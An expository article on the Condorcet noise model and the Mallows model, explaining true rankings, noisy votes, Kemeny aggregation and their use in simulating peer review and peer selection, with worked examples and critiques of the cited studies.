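# The Condorcet noise model: true rankings, noisy votes and peer review

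## The assumption of a true ranking seen by imperfect judges

The Condorcet noise model is a probability model of disagreement between voters. It is based on the assumption that the candidates have a true order of merit, which nobody can observe, and that each voter reports that order with random errors. It is named after the Marquis de Condorcet, the French mathematician and political philosopher who set out the idea in 1785. Voting theorists use the model to work out which voting rules are most likely to find the truth. Researchers who study peer review use it to test ways of choosing papers and grant proposals, with reviewers as the voters and papers or proposals as the candidates.

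Suppose three reviewers read the same four papers, A, B, C and D, and each puts them in order.

| | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer 1 | A | B | D | C |
| Reviewer 2 | B | A | C | D |
| Reviewer 3 | C | A | B | D |

All three reviewers rank A and B above D. On each of the other four pairs, one reviewer disagrees with the other two, and paper C is last in one ranking and first in another. An editor with room for two papers has to use these rankings to choose them.

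### Mistakes or different values

Perhaps reviewer 1 missed the point of C's main argument, or reviewer 3 missed a flaw in it. Or perhaps neither made a mistake, and they disagree because C is original but careless, and reviewer 3 values originality while reviewer 1 values care.

The economist Young (1994) calls these two views "rationalist" and "relativist" in *Optimal Group Decisions*. Rationalists think opinions differ because people misperceive the merit of the options, and that voting should find the order most likely to be correct. Without errors of judgement, voters "would all agree on the best choice", as Young (1995) puts it in *Optimal Voting Rules*. Relativists think opinions differ because people hold different values, and that voting should find a fair compromise. The rationalist view is older, but the relativist view has dominated modern work on voting, which follows the economist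 Kenneth Arrow in treating a vote as a way to combine diverse preferences.

The table cannot settle which view fits the three reviewers, because the same lists could arise under either. The answer depends on whether the judges share an objective. Young gives the example of a central bank's board whose members all want the highest long-run growth but disagree about whether lower or higher interest rates will bring it. One of the two policies is better for growth, so some members are mistaken. Reviewers resemble that board to the extent that they agree on what makes a paper good, and people dispute how much they agree.

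Condorcet was a rationalist. His theory assumes that one choice is objectively best, another second-best and so on, and that voters sometimes misperceive this order (Young 1990, *Condorcet's theory of voting*). He argued this in his *Essai* of 1785, which people cite but few read. According to Barnett, in *The French Connection*, the book has a 191-page preface and a 304-page body, and only a small part of it is about voting theory.

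Condorcet worked among scientists who ranked other scientists, somewhat as peer reviewers do. He was Secretary of the French Academy of Sciences, whose members voted to rank the candidates for new places and sent the ranked list to the King, who sometimes ignored it. According to Urken's *Grokking Condorcet's 1785 Essai*, members lobbied for their favourites and described them as the "meritorious" choices, without discussing preferences at all. They thus talked as if merit were the only thing in question.

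### Two candidates

With two candidates the calculation is short. Young takes 100 voters, each of whom picks the better of a and b 60% of the time. They split 55 to 45 in favour of a. If a really is better, the probability of that split is

100!/(55! 45!) × 0.6⁵⁵ × 0.4⁴⁵.

If b is better, the 55 were wrong and the 45 were right, and the two exponents swap. Dividing the first probability by the second leaves (0.6/0.4)¹⁰, or about 58. The observed vote is therefore about 58 times as probable when a is better as when b is.

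Statisticians call this maximum likelihood estimation. It picks the hypothesis under which the observed votes would have been most probable, which here is "a is better". The 58 is the ratio of the vote's probabilities under the two hypotheses. The probability that a is better also depends on how likely each hypothesis seemed before the vote. If they seemed equally likely, it is 98.3%.

Young confuses the two quantities a page later. In the example, twelve jurors, each right 60% of the time, all vote to convict, and Young puts the chance that the defendant is innocent at less than one in 50,000. But that is roughly the chance that twelve such jurors would all convict an innocent person (0.4¹², or one in 60,000). The chance that the defendant is innocent given the verdict, by the method in Young's footnote, is about one in 130.

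McLean (2019) states in *Precursors to Public Choice* that confidence in a jury's verdict depends on p, the probability that each juror is right, and on the size of the majority minus the size of the minority. For a given p, a vote of 10 to 0 therefore carries the same weight as 55 to 45 or 505 to 495. But a thousand independent voters who are each right 60% of the time should split close to 600 to 400, so a vote of 505 to 495 is a sign that the assumed p is wrong or that the votes were not independent.

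Condorcet's jury theorem extends the argument to groups of any size. The modern version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* assumes that voters are right or wrong independently of one another, and that each is right with the same probability, above one half. The probability that the majority is right then rises with the (odd) number of voters and approaches 1. If each voter's probability of being right is below one half, larger groups do worse.

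How much majority voting helps depends on the number of voters. At p = 0.6, a majority of 101 voters is right about 98% of the time. A majority of three, a more typical number of reviewers, is right 64.8% of the time, which is not much better than the 60% for one person.

Independence is the harder condition to believe. Reviewers who never speak to one another still read the same manuscript, and if its main figure misleads one of them, it will probably mislead the others. Secret, separate votes do not remove such common causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a dilemma. One can restore independence by considering only cases that share common causes, such as papers with a subtle flaw that most readers miss. But in those cases each reviewer is more likely to be wrong than right, so the competence condition fails. The entry concludes that large groups may well be more reliable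 than small ones, but calls the idea that huge groups become infallible "untenable".

### More than two candidates

To carry the argument to a longer list of candidates, Young makes three assumptions, and together they define the Condorcet noise model:

1. The candidates have one true order, the same for every voter. This order is the ground truth.
2. Given any two candidates, each voter picks the better one with the same probability p, which is above one half.
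3. Each of these judgements is independent of every other, both across voters and across the pairs that one voter compares.

Young concedes that one can quibble with the realism of these assumptions, but defends them because they simplify the calculations. They are stronger than they look, since the second implies that a reviewer is as likely to confuse the best paper with the worst as with the second-best, and that all reviewers are equally accurate.

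The assumption that voters are equally competent is easy to relax if we know how accurate each voter is. Young imagines a five-member central bank committee in which two members have been right 90% of the time and three 60% of the time. The best rule weights each vote by log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the voter's probability of being right, so each strong member's vote counts about 5.4 times as much as a weak member's. Ignoring the weak members would throw away information, since they are right more often than not. Editors seldom have such track records for their reviewers, which may be why the equal-competence version remains the usual starting point.

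Under the third assumption, a voter judges each pair separately and so can prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, which no ranking can express. The Mallows model, which is closely related to Condorcet's, avoids this problem by generating complete rankings. Condorcet did not think voters were as uniform as the simple model assumes. Urken lists unequal competence, members who influence one another's votes, and bad faith among the complications that the *Essai* discusses.

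A reviewer casts a pairwise vote by placing one paper above another. The four papers form six pairs, so the three reviewers cast 18 pairwise votes in total.

The Kendall tau distance between two rankings is the number of pairs that they put in opposite order. Reviewers 1 and 2 are at distance 2, because they disagree about A against B and about C against D. Reviewers 1 and 3 are at distance 3, because they disagree about the three pairs that involve C. The largest possible distance for four papers is 6, between a ranking and its reverse.

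A paper's Borda score is the number of papers each reviewer ranks below it, summed over all reviewers. It is named after Condorcet's colleague Jean-Charles de Borda, who proposed the method to the Academy in 1770. Paper A scores 7, B 6, C 4 and D 1.

Maximum likelihood works as it did for two candidates, but with more hypotheses to compare. Suppose the true order is A, B, C, D. Then 14 of the 18 pairwise votes are correct and 4 are mistakes, and the probability of the votes is proportional to p¹⁴(1 − p)⁴. None of the other 23 possible orders agrees with more than 13 of the votes. So A, B, C, D is the maximum likelihood estimate for any p above one half, even though no reviewer submitted that order.

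It also has the smallest total distance from the three lists: 1 from reviewer 1, 1 from reviewer 2 and 2 from reviewer 3, which adds up to the same four dissenting votes. A relativist could therefore choose it too, as a compromise. Young emphasizes this agreement, which sometimes lets an editor use the rule without deciding what the disagreement was about. But an editor who calls the result "probably correct" is taking the rationalist side.

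Even on that side, the evidence from three reviewers is thin. At p = 0.6, the winning order is only 1.5 times as likely as reviewer 1's list. If all 24 orders seemed equally likely at the start, A, B, C, D is the best single guess, but the chance that it is exactly right is only about one in six.

### Papers, places and reviewers

Real reviewers read only some of the papers. In the usual setting, n papers compete for k places, and each reviewer ranks m of them, called the reviewer's bundle.

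*PeerNomination* (Lev, Mattei and colleagues, 2023) studies peer selection, in which the authors are also the reviewers. Each of n authors submits one proposal and reviews m others, and each proposal receives m reviews. In this setting, a reviewer is truthful if they report the order as they perceive it, even if they perceive it wrongly.

When bundles are small, most pairs of papers are never directly compared. With n = 100 and m = 5, each reviewer compares 10 pairs and the whole group makes 1,000 comparisons, but there are 4,950 pairs. Any overall ranking has to order the remaining pairs, about four-fifths of the total, through chains of other comparisons or through scores.

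The US National Science Foundation has piloted a scheme in which grant applicants review one another's proposals, and it used Borda scores to combine the reviews. *Strategyproof Peer Selection using Randomization, Partitioning, and Apportionment* (2016) points out that the scheme implicitly relies on Condorcet's premise that the proposals have a true ordering, which the reviewers observe with noise.

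Nobody has a list of the right proposals, so nobody can check how often such a scheme picks them. Researchers therefore use the noise model as a benchmark. A researcher fixes a true order, generates noisy reviews from it by computer, gives a selection procedure only the reviews, and compares the k papers it selects with the true top k. The share of the true top k that the procedure selects is its recall. If the true order of the four papers is A, B, C, D and there are two places, a procedure that selects A and C has a recall of one half. Lev and colleagues ask what a ground truth could represent if nobody has direct access to it, but they still assume one because it lets them measure procedures and compare them objectively. They describe the assumption as an idealisation of scientific communities whose members would agree on a proposal's value after examining it carefully. Where reviewers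 would still disagree, as the admirers and critics of paper C might, there may be no true order, even though the simulation assumes one.

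## How the model turns a true ranking into noisy votes

The Condorcet noise model generates a vote by taking each pair of candidates in the true ranking and, independently of the other pairs, keeping their order with probability p and reversing it otherwise. Meir, Amir and colleagues (2019), in *General-Domain Truth Discovery via Average Proximity*, write the result as a string of zeros and ones, with one digit per pair. If the true ranking is A, B, C, D and a 1 marks a mistake, the vote B, A, C, D becomes 100000, and its Kendall tau distance from the truth is the number of 1s. They also let p vary between voters, so that some make more mistakes than others.

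Suppose the true order of three candidates is A, B, C, and a voter orders each pair correctly with probability p = 0.6. The voter's three coin flips, one for each pair, can land in eight ways. Six of these form a ranking, and the other two form a cycle, such as A over B, B over C and C over A.

| Vote | Pairs wrong | Probability from the coins | Probability once cycles are gone |
|---|---|---|---|
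| A, B, C | 0 | 0.216 | 27/95 (0.28) |
| A, C, B | 1 | 0.144 | 18/95 (0.19) |
| B, A, C | 1 | 0.144 | 18/95 (0.19) |
| B, C, A | 2 | 0.096 | 12/95 (0.13) |
| C, A, B | 2 | 0.096 | 12/95 (0.13) |
| C, B, A | 3 | 0.064 | 8/95 (0.08) |
| A over B, B over C, C over A | 1 | 0.144 | – |
| A over C, C over B, B over A | 2 | 0.096 | – |

The two cycles have a combined probability of 0.24, so almost one vote in four is not a ranking at all.

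### Discarding the cycles

A reviewer who fills in a ranked list cannot submit a cycle. The usual remedy, which Elkind and Shah describe in *Electing the Most Probable Without Eliminating the Irrational*, is to discard a cyclic vote and toss all the coins again until they produce a ranking. The last column of the table shows the resulting probabilities. The true order is the most likely vote, with probability 27/95, or about 0.28. The best candidate, A, comes first with probability 9/19, or about 0.47, whereas with the coins alone A beat both rivals with probability 0.36. The probability rises because A never beats both rivals in a cycle, so all the discarded votes are ones in which A lost to at least one rival.

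The same step leads from the coins to a formula. Let N be the number of pairs, which is n(n − 1)/2 for n candidates. A vote with d mistakes needs N − d correct tosses and d wrong ones, so its probability is

pᴺ⁻ᵈ × (1 − p)ᵈ = pᴺ × ((1 − p)/p)ᵈ.

The factor pᴺ is the same for every vote. It therefore cancels when we drop the cycles and scale up what remains so that the probabilities add to 1. Writing φ for (1 − p)/p, the probability of a ranking at Kendall tau distance d from the truth is

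φᵈ / Z,

where Z is the sum of φᵈ over all possible rankings. This is the Mallows model, which takes its name from the statistician Colin Mallows, who published it in 1957. Each further pair out of order multiplies the probability by φ, the dispersion. At φ = 0 every vote is the true order, and at φ = 1 all orders are equally likely.

In the example φ is 0.4/0.6, or 2/3. The six rankings have weights 1, 2/3, 2/3, 4/9, 4/9 and 8/27, which add up to 95/27, and dividing by that sum gives the fractions in the table. Nobody has to add up the weights of all the rankings for a longer list, because Z has a short formula, which Boehmer, Faliszewski and Kraiczy (2024) give in *Properties of the Mallows Model Depending on the Number of Alternatives*:

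Z = (1 + φ) × (1 + φ + φ²) × … × (1 + φ + … + φⁿ⁻¹).

For three candidates this is 5/3 × 19/9, which is again 95/27.

Authors use the names loosely. Elkind and Shah treat "Condorcet noise model" as another name for the Mallows model, while Meir and colleagues call the version that keeps the cycles the "Independent Condorcet Noise model". Elkind and Shah also say that Young's calculations for the most likely winner appear to use the version with cycles, although he meant to study rankings.

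A cycle is also not necessarily a mistake. Suppose a reviewer prefers whichever of two papers is better on at least two of three criteria. From best to worst, the papers rank A, B, C on originality, B, C, A on rigour, and C, A, B on clarity. Then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, even though the reviewer has made no mistake. Elkind and Shah study a model for such cases, in which the truth itself may contain cycles, so there may be no best candidate. The Mallows model excludes cycles from both the truth and the votes.

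### Distant pairs become easier

With the coin flips alone, a voter gets each pair right with the same probability, but removing the cycles makes these probabilities unequal. In the example, the voter still ranks A above B, and B above C, with probability 0.60 each, but now ranks A above C with probability 63/95, or about 0.66.

If the true order is A, B, C, a ranking cannot get only the pair A and C wrong. Putting C above A forces B to be above A or below C, either of which is a second mistake. A vote whose only mistake is C over A is a cycle (A over B, B over C, C over A), and the procedure throws it out. In general, a ranking that reverses two candidates who are d places apart in the true order contains at least d mistakes, one for the pair itself and at least one for each candidate between them.

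The probability of ranking two true neighbours correctly stays at exactly p. Swapping A and B in any ranking that has A above B, while leaving C in place, adds one mistake in total, because C is worse than both and the number of mistakes involving C doesn't change. Each ranking with A above B is therefore 1/φ times as probable as the same ranking with A and B swapped, so the probability that A is above B is 1/(1 + φ), which equals p.

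For candidates d places apart, a formula that Boehmer and colleagues derive gives the probability of the correct order as

[1 − (1 − φ) d φᵈ / (1 − φᵈ)] / (1 − φᵈ⁺¹).

At φ = 2/3, a vote ranks two candidates in their true order with probability 0.72 if they are three places apart in the true ranking, and 0.94 if they are nine places apart. This probability does not depend on the total number of candidates.

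The Mallows model is more plausible than the independent coins in this respect, but it measures the distance between papers by their places in the ranking rather than by their merit. An outstanding paper and an ordinary one ranked just below it are therefore as hard to tell apart as the fiftieth and fifty-first papers. Models that add noise to scores can avoid this problem. Elkind and Shah call the Mallows model "somewhat unrealistic" and say it is widely used partly because a single number controls the noise.

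### Drawing votes by repeated insertion

Tossing coins until they form a ranking is impractical for long lists, and a simulation with 130 proposals would never finish its first vote. With four candidates and p = 0.6, about 60% of attempts end in a cycle. With nine, only about one attempt in 67,000 produces a ranking.

Repeated insertion produces votes with the same distribution without restarts. It adds the candidates to the vote one at a time, in their true order, starting with the best. *Robust Voting Rules from Algorithmic Robust Statistics* (2021) calls this procedure standard and credits it to a 2004 paper by Doignon and colleagues. The steps for the three candidates, with φ = 2/3, are as follows.

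1. Write down A.
2. Put B below A or above it, with weights 1 and φ. The probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4.
3. Put C at the bottom, in the middle or at the top, with weights 1, φ and φ². The probabilities are 9/19, 6/19 and 4/19.

The vote A, B, C results from placing B below A and then C at the bottom, which has probability 0.6 × 9/19 = 27/95, as before.

The procedure works because each newcomer is worse than every candidate already in the list, so each candidate the newcomer passes on the way up adds exactly one wrong pair and one factor of φ. Later insertions do not change the order of those already placed, so the factors multiply to φᵈ, and A's chance of standing above B does not depend on how many weaker candidates follow. The sums of the weights at each step, 1 + φ and 1 + φ + φ², multiply to Z, which gives its short formula.

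The number of operations grows with the square of the number of candidates, according to *MenuNet* (2026), a paper on matching markets that still uses the method to simulate preferences. For 130 proposals, that is on the order of 17,000 operations per reviewer, which a computer does almost instantly.

The Mallows model can also generate a vote from the top down, which *Choosing to Rank* (2018) describes as repeated selection. The voter picks a favourite, then a favourite among those left, and so on. At each pick, the remaining candidate highest in the true ranking has weight 1, the next φ, the next φ², and so on. In the example, the voter picks A first with probability 9/19 and then B with probability 0.6, so the vote's probability is again 27/95.

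### Reviewers who report only their top choices

Repeated selection is useful when reviewers name only their favourites. In the selection procedure PeerNomination, for example, each reviewer nominates a fixed share of their bundle, so the simulation can stop after that many picks. In theory, the reviewer still has a complete ranking in mind, but we see only the top of it.

Another approach is to define a noise model for short lists themselves. Haddadan and Ahmadian (2025), in *Generalized Top-k Mallows Model for Ranked Choices*, study a version in which the truth and the votes are both lists of k favourites, with all other candidates tied below them. To measure the distance between two lists, each pair in opposite order counts as 1, and each pair that is ordered in one list but tied in the other counts as a penalty set by the user of the model. If the true top two are A and B, and a reviewer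 lists D and then C, the reviewer has reversed four pairs. The penalty applies to two more, because A and B are tied in the reviewer's list and C and D are tied in the true one.

This model has no convenient formula for Z, so simple insertion no longer works. Haddadan and Ahmadian's sampler first draws which of the true favourites appear on the list, then builds the list by insertion. The preparation time roughly doubles with each extra place on the list, which is manageable for three or ten nominations. They fitted the model to people's top-ten lists from 100 kinds of sushi, where it predicted choices much better than the multinomial logit, a standard model that gives each item a fixed score. This is some evidence that the model suits short lists, but the data were tastes in sushi, for which nobody assumes a true order.

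### Reviewers who see only a bundle

Most reviewers see only a bundle of the proposals. *Strategyproof Peer Selection using Randomization, Partitioning, and Apportionment* first draws a noisy ranking of all the proposals for each reviewer, then deletes those outside the reviewer's bundle. This assumes that a reviewer who saw every proposal could rank them all.

*Aggregating Incomplete and Noisy Rankings* (Fotakis, Kalavasis and Stavropoulos, 2020) instead applies the noise to the bundle itself. In its selective Mallows model, the reviewer starts from the true order of the m papers in the bundle, and the probability of a vote depends on how many pairs of those papers are in the wrong order. Papers outside the bundle have no effect. If every bundle holds all n papers, this is the ordinary Mallows model. If every bundle holds two papers, the votes are independent coin tosses with p = 1/(1 +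 φ). The selective model therefore includes both versions of Condorcet's idea as special cases.

The choice can greatly affect a reviewer's accuracy. For example, suppose φ = 2/3 and a reviewer receives only the best and worst of 130 papers. In the selective model, the two papers are neighbours within the bundle, so the reviewer ranks them correctly 60% of the time. If the simulation instead ranks all 130 papers and then deletes the other 128, the reviewer is almost certain to rank the two correctly.

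The same is true of a more typical bundle. With 130 papers, bundles of nine and φ = 0.5, each reviewer compares 36 pairs. Reviewers make about half a mistake each on average if the model applies the noise to the complete list, and more than six if it applies the noise to the bundle.

Both versions are hard to believe. In the first, a reviewer can easily tell the 20th paper from the 40th because 19 papers rank between them, most of which the reviewer has never read. One defence is that the number of places between two papers stands in for a real difference in quality. The selective model ignores such differences. If nothing in the reviewer's bundle ranks between a brilliant paper and a hopeless one, they are as hard to tell apart as two papers of nearly equal quality. Real reviewers are presumably somewhere between the two models.

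### Why φ is a misleading scale

Reviewers with φ = 0.5 are much closer to perfect than to random. They swap two neighbouring candidates with probability φ/(1 + φ), which is one third at φ = 0.5 and one half at φ = 1. *Strategyproof Peer Selection using Randomization, Partitioning, and Apportionment* describes φ itself as this probability, as an intuition. Reviewers swap candidates that are further apart less often, and most pairs in a long list are far apart. In a complete ranking of 130 proposals, φ = 0.5 puts about 1.5% of all pairs in the wrong order, compared with 50% for a random ranking. Even at φ = 0.95, where reviewers swap neighbours almost half the time, the share is only 22%.

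In *Peer Selection with Noisy Assessments*, Lev, Mattei and colleagues (2021) simulated 200 reviewers who each had to name the best three of nine candidates. At φ = 0.5, only a few reviewers named a wrong candidate. Reviewers were unlikely to name two wrong candidates until φ reached about 0.95.

These reviewers are surprisingly accurate, and the likely reason is that the noise went into the complete ranking before the bundles came out of it. Lev and colleagues built their simulations on the code behind *Strategyproof Peer Selection using Randomization, Partitioning, and Apportionment*, which works that way. If the noise applies to the nine papers alone, the same task is much harder at the same φ:

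| φ | No wrong names | One | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 33% | 57% | 9% | under 1% |
| 0.8 | 6% | 44% | 42% | 7% |
| 0.95 | 2% | 27% | 53% | 19% |
| 1 | 1% | 21% | 54% | 24% |

So a value of φ means little unless we also know which list the noise applied to. The last row holds for either version, since at φ = 1 the reviewer names three papers at random. That row contradicts a remark by Lev and colleagues that reviewers start to get all three names wrong only when they actively oppose the true order, because random guessing gets all three wrong about a quarter of the time.

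*Strategyproof Peer Selection using Randomization, Partitioning, and Apportionment* found that φ had a negligible effect on how well the procedures recovered the true top proposals unless it was at least 0.95. Mattei, Turrini and Zhydkov (2020) reported much the same in the paper that introduced PeerNomination. These results are weak evidence that the procedures cope well with noise, because the votes contained hardly any noise over most of the range of φ. Lev and colleagues, who include Mattei, Turrini and Zhydkov, later wrote that earlier tests, including their own, had covered only very mild levels of noise.

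The meaning of φ also depends on the number of candidates, even when every voter ranks them all. At φ = 0.5, a vote on 10 candidates gets 16% of the pairs wrong on average, and a vote on 100 candidates gets 2% wrong. This is because the number of mistakes grows roughly in proportion to the number of candidates, while the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of that number. The probability that the best candidate comes first stays close to 1 − φ, because the model in effect adds each extra candidate at the bottom of the true order, where it is unlikely to be ranked first.

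Boehmer and colleagues compared this with three collections of real rankings: American college football teams as ranked by media outlets, the daily most-played songs on Spotify, and cyclists' results in the stages of the Tour de France. In all three, the level of disagreement stayed about the same however many items were ranked. The model can match this only if φ rises with the length of the list. For Spotify, φ was around 0.6 with 50 to 60 songs and around 0.8 with 160, though nothing suggests that listeners were less consistent in the longer lists.

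They therefore recommend a normalised dispersion, which sets the expected number of mistakes as a share of the number a random ranking would make. A value of 0.5 then means half as many mistakes as a random ranking, for any number of candidates, and the computer searches for the φ that produces this share. This amounts to assuming that extra candidates are of random quality and fall between the existing ones, which makes neighbours harder to tell apart.

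None of the three collections contains peer reviews, and Boehmer and colleagues allow that the ordinary φ may suit cases where every added candidate is worse than those already there. A growing conference does not seem to be one of these cases, since good papers arrive along with bad ones. Either way, their warning applies to a study that holds φ fixed, doubles the number of papers and finds that a selection procedure does better. The procedure may scale well, or the reviewers may simply have become more accurate as the list grew.

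### Reviewers who reverse the true order

At φ = 1 a vote carries no information. Some reviewers might do worse and tend to prefer the weaker paper. Lev and colleagues call these reviewers contrarian and extend the scale to 2 to include them. For φ between 1 and 2, the simulation draws a Mallows vote around the reverse of the true order, with dispersion 2 − φ. A reviewer with φ = 1.2 thus votes like a reviewer with φ = 0.8 who mistakes the reversed order for the true one. At φ = 2 every vote is the exact reverse of the true order.

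Contrarian reviewers correspond to a Condorcet coin with p below one half. At φ = 1.2 they put true neighbours in the right order 44% of the time, which is only slightly worse than chance. But if the noise applies to a complete ranking of 120 proposals, the size that Lev and colleagues used, such a reviewer gets about 94% of all pairs backwards. If it applies only to a bundle of nine, the figure is 64%.

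Lev and colleagues use the extended scale to mix good and bad reviewers in one population. In one setting, accurate reviewers have φ = 0.5 and the rest vote at random. In the other, accurate reviewers have φ = 0.8 and contrarians have φ = 1.2. Contrarians do more damage than random voters, but they are more consistent, so comparing reviewers with one another is more likely to expose them.

If contrarians make up half of the population, reversing the true order only swaps the roles of contrarians and everyone else, so the votes follow the same pattern. No procedure could then determine from the votes alone which of the two orders is true.

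The setting also covers only a narrow kind of bad faith, that of a contrarian who reverses everything. A reviewer who ranks eight papers honestly and puts a rival's paper last would get only a few pairs wrong, and so would count as fairly accurate on this scale.

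## Estimating the whole ranking from the votes

Estimation runs the noise model backwards: we have the votes and want the true order behind them. Suppose the voters cast T pairwise votes in total, and s of these agree with some ranking R. Young calls s the support for R. If R is the true order, those s votes are correct and the other T − s are mistakes, so the probability of the votes is proportional to

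pˢ × (1 − p)ᵀ⁻ˢ = (1 − p)ᵀ × (p/(1 − p))ˢ.

The factor (1 − p)ᵀ is the same for every ranking. Since p is above one half, p/(1 − p) is above 1, so the probability rises with s. The maximum likelihood estimate is therefore the ranking with the most support, and finding it does not require knowing the value of p.

This is the Kemeny ranking, named after the mathematician John Kemeny, who proposed it in 1959 as a way to average opinions, not to estimate the truth. The Mallows model leads to the same ranking. In that model, the probability of the votes is φ raised to the total Kendall tau distance between R and the votes, divided by Z once for each voter. Z does not depend on R, so the most likely ranking is the one with the smallest total distance, which also has the fewest dissenting pairwise votes.

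### Condorcet's cycle

If the majority decisions on all the pairs fit together into a ranking, that ranking is the Kemeny ranking, because any other would go against at least one majority. Estimating the ranking is harder when the majorities form a cycle. In an example from Condorcet's *Essai*, 60 voters compare three options. They prefer a to b by 33 to 27, b to c by 42 to 18, and c to a by 35 to 25. Young suggests treating the options as three ways to reduce crime: more police, longer prison sentences, and training for former convicts. One of them reduces crime most per dollar, so a correct order exists even though the majorities contradict one another.

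The support for the ranking a, b, c is 100, the sum of the 33 votes for a over b, the 42 for b over c, and the 25 for a over c. The table gives the support for all six rankings and the probability that each is the true order, assuming all six were equally likely before the vote.

| Ranking | Support | Probability at p = 0.6 | Probability at p = 0.51 |
|---|---|---|---|
| b, c, a | 104 | 82% | 27% |
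| a, b, c | 100 | 16% | 23% |
| b, a, c | 94 | 1.4% | 18% |
| c, a, b | 86 | 0.06% | 13% |
| c, b, a | 80 | under 0.01% | 10% |
| a, c, b | 76 | under 0.01% | 9% |

The most likely ranking is b, c, a for any p above one half, but how far we should trust it depends on p. If voters do only slightly better than a coin toss, even the most likely ranking is probably wrong.

With three options, a shortcut is to ignore the smallest majority in the cycle. Young calls this Condorcet's rule of three. Here the smallest majority is the one for a over b. Ignoring it leaves b over c and c over a, which gives the ranking b, c, a. Borda's method instead gives b, a, c, with scores of 69, 58 and 53, although a majority prefers c to a.

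### Where Condorcet went wrong

Young writes that, with more than three options, Condorcet "seems to have become confused" and did not get the correct answer. Condorcet's text is obscure here, but he appears to have meant that the smallest majorities should be dropped one at a time until the rest are consistent. That can fail when one majority belongs to two cycles.

Suppose 60 voters rank four candidates. They prefer a to b by 35 to 25, and b to each of c and d by 42 to 18. They also prefer c to d by 36 to 24, c to a by 33 to 27, and d to a by 34 to 26. The smallest majority is for c over a, and dropping it still leaves a cycle of a, b and d. Also dropping the next smallest, for d over a, leaves the order a, b, c, d, which has a support of 208.

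But the majority for a over b is part of every cycle, so overruling it alone would have removed them all. This gives the order b, c, d, a, with a support of 212. At p = 0.6 that order is about five times as likely as the other, and it puts a last instead of first. The correct method has to compare the total support lost under different sets of reversals, which dropping the weakest majorities one at a time does not do.

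### Voters of known accuracy

The same derivation shows how to weight voters whose accuracy differs. If voter i judges each pair correctly with probability pᵢ, and sᵢ of this voter's pairwise votes agree with R, then the logarithm of the likelihood is a constant plus the sum of

sᵢ × log(pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ))

over all voters. The most likely ranking is now the one with the most weighted support, and the weights are the same as in Young's central bank example. On that committee, where each of the two strong members has about 5.4 times the weight of each of the three weak ones, one strong member and two weak ones can outvote the other two.

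In a small group, one reviewer's weight can make the other votes irrelevant. With equal weights, the three reviewers' lists (A, B, D, C; B, A, C, D; and C, A, B, D) gave the Kemeny ranking A, B, C, D. If reviewer 3 is right 90% of the time and the others 60%, reviewer 3 outweighs the other two together on every pair, and the Kemeny ranking is reviewer 3's list. Any accuracy above about 69% for reviewer 3 would have the same effect. The estimate therefore depends heavily on the assumed accuracies, which some selection procedures try to infer from the reviews.

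### The cost of computing the ranking

Four papers have 24 possible orders, and 20 papers have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸. An efficient method would have to avoid checking them all, but the problem is NP-hard, so computer scientists don't expect any algorithm to solve every case in time that grows only as a power of the number of papers.

Cycles make a Kemeny ranking hard to find. Draw an arrow from the winner to the loser of each pair and label it with the size of the majority. Finding a Kemeny ranking then means finding the set of arrows with the smallest total majority whose reversal removes every cycle, as Peters (2026) explains in *Kemeny Rank Aggregation is NP-Hard for Three Voters*. This is a standard hard problem in graph theory, and it stays hard with very few voters. Dwork and colleagues proved this in 2001 for four voters and every larger even number, but left the case of three open. In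 July 2026, Peters showed that the problem is also hard for three voters. An AI model, GPT 5.6 Sol Ultra, found the proof, and Peters then simplified it and formalised it in the proof-checking language Lean. With two voters the problem is trivial, since either voter's own list is a Kemeny ranking.

Madarasi (2026), in *The Complexity of Kemeny Aggregation with Three Rankings*, independently proved the three-voter result and extended it to the most likely ranking under the Mallows model. Madarasi also identifies an easy case, in which more than two-thirds of the voters agree on every pair and the majorities therefore cannot form a cycle. A single ranking can agree with at most two of the three steps in a cycle of three, so the three majorities cannot all exceed two-thirds. With three reviewers, this condition requires all three to give the same ranking, so it doesn't help when they disagree.

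These are worst-case results, and the problem is easier when the votes come from the noise model. Independent draws from a Mallows distribution cluster around the true order, and an algorithm by Braverman and Mossel finds their Kemeny ranking efficiently with high probability, as Fotakis and colleagues note. Young thought in 1994 that modern computers had made the issue "largely moot". This is roughly right for votes that fit the model, but less clear for real reviewers, whose disagreements may contain more cycles.

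Approximate methods are faster, but their guarantees can be very weak. One method chooses the ranking that minimises the total number of places candidates move from their positions in the voters' lists. According to *Robust large-scale approximate solutions of the constrained Kemeny aggregation ranking problem* (2026), this ranking has at most twice as many dissenting pairwise votes as the Kemeny ranking. But in Condorcet's example, the best of the six possible rankings has 76 dissenting votes and the worst has 104, so even the worst is within that limit. Every ranking is within the limit whenever fewer than two-thirds of the pairwise votes agree with the Kemeny ranking, which is when the votes are noisy and a good method matters most.

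### How many votes it takes

The Kemeny ranking is the best guess from the votes we have, but it may still be poor. In *When Do Noisy Votes Reveal the Truth?*, Caragiannis, Procaccia and Shah (2015) asked how many complete rankings a rule needs to recover the exact true order with a given probability, whatever that order is. They proved that under the Mallows model, no rule needs fewer than Kemeny's rule with ties broken at random. Being the maximum likelihood rule is not enough to guarantee this, since they also constructed a noise model in which the maximum likelihood rule needs more votes than another rule.

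Their main theorem covers every rule that returns the majority order whenever the pairwise majorities form a ranking. These rules include Kemeny's rule and Copeland's method, which orders candidates by the number of others they beat. For all of them, the number of votes needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates.

The argument has two steps. Each voter orders any given pair correctly with probability at least p, however long the list is. By a standard bound called Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that V voters fail to produce a correct majority on that pair is at most

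e^(−V(2p − 1)²/2).

Then we add up this probability over all n(n − 1)/2 pairs. If the sum is at most 5%, every majority is correct with probability at least 95%, and so is the ranking. The number of pairs grows with the square of n, but the probability of an error on each pair falls exponentially with V, so a few more voters make up for many more candidates. At p = 0.6, about 340 voters are enough for 10 candidates, 580 for 100, and 810 for 1,000. (The published proof has an exponent four times too large, which affects these figures but not the logarithm.)

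Under any rule, the number of votes needed must grow at least logarithmically with the number of papers, n. Swapping two neighbours in the true order gives another order that explains the votes almost as well, and there are n − 1 such orders. Each vote can favour the true order over any one of them by a factor of at most 1/φ. With 100 papers and p = 0.6, any rule needs at least 12 complete rankings to have an even chance of finding the exact order, so three reviewers would be too few even if each read all 100 papers.

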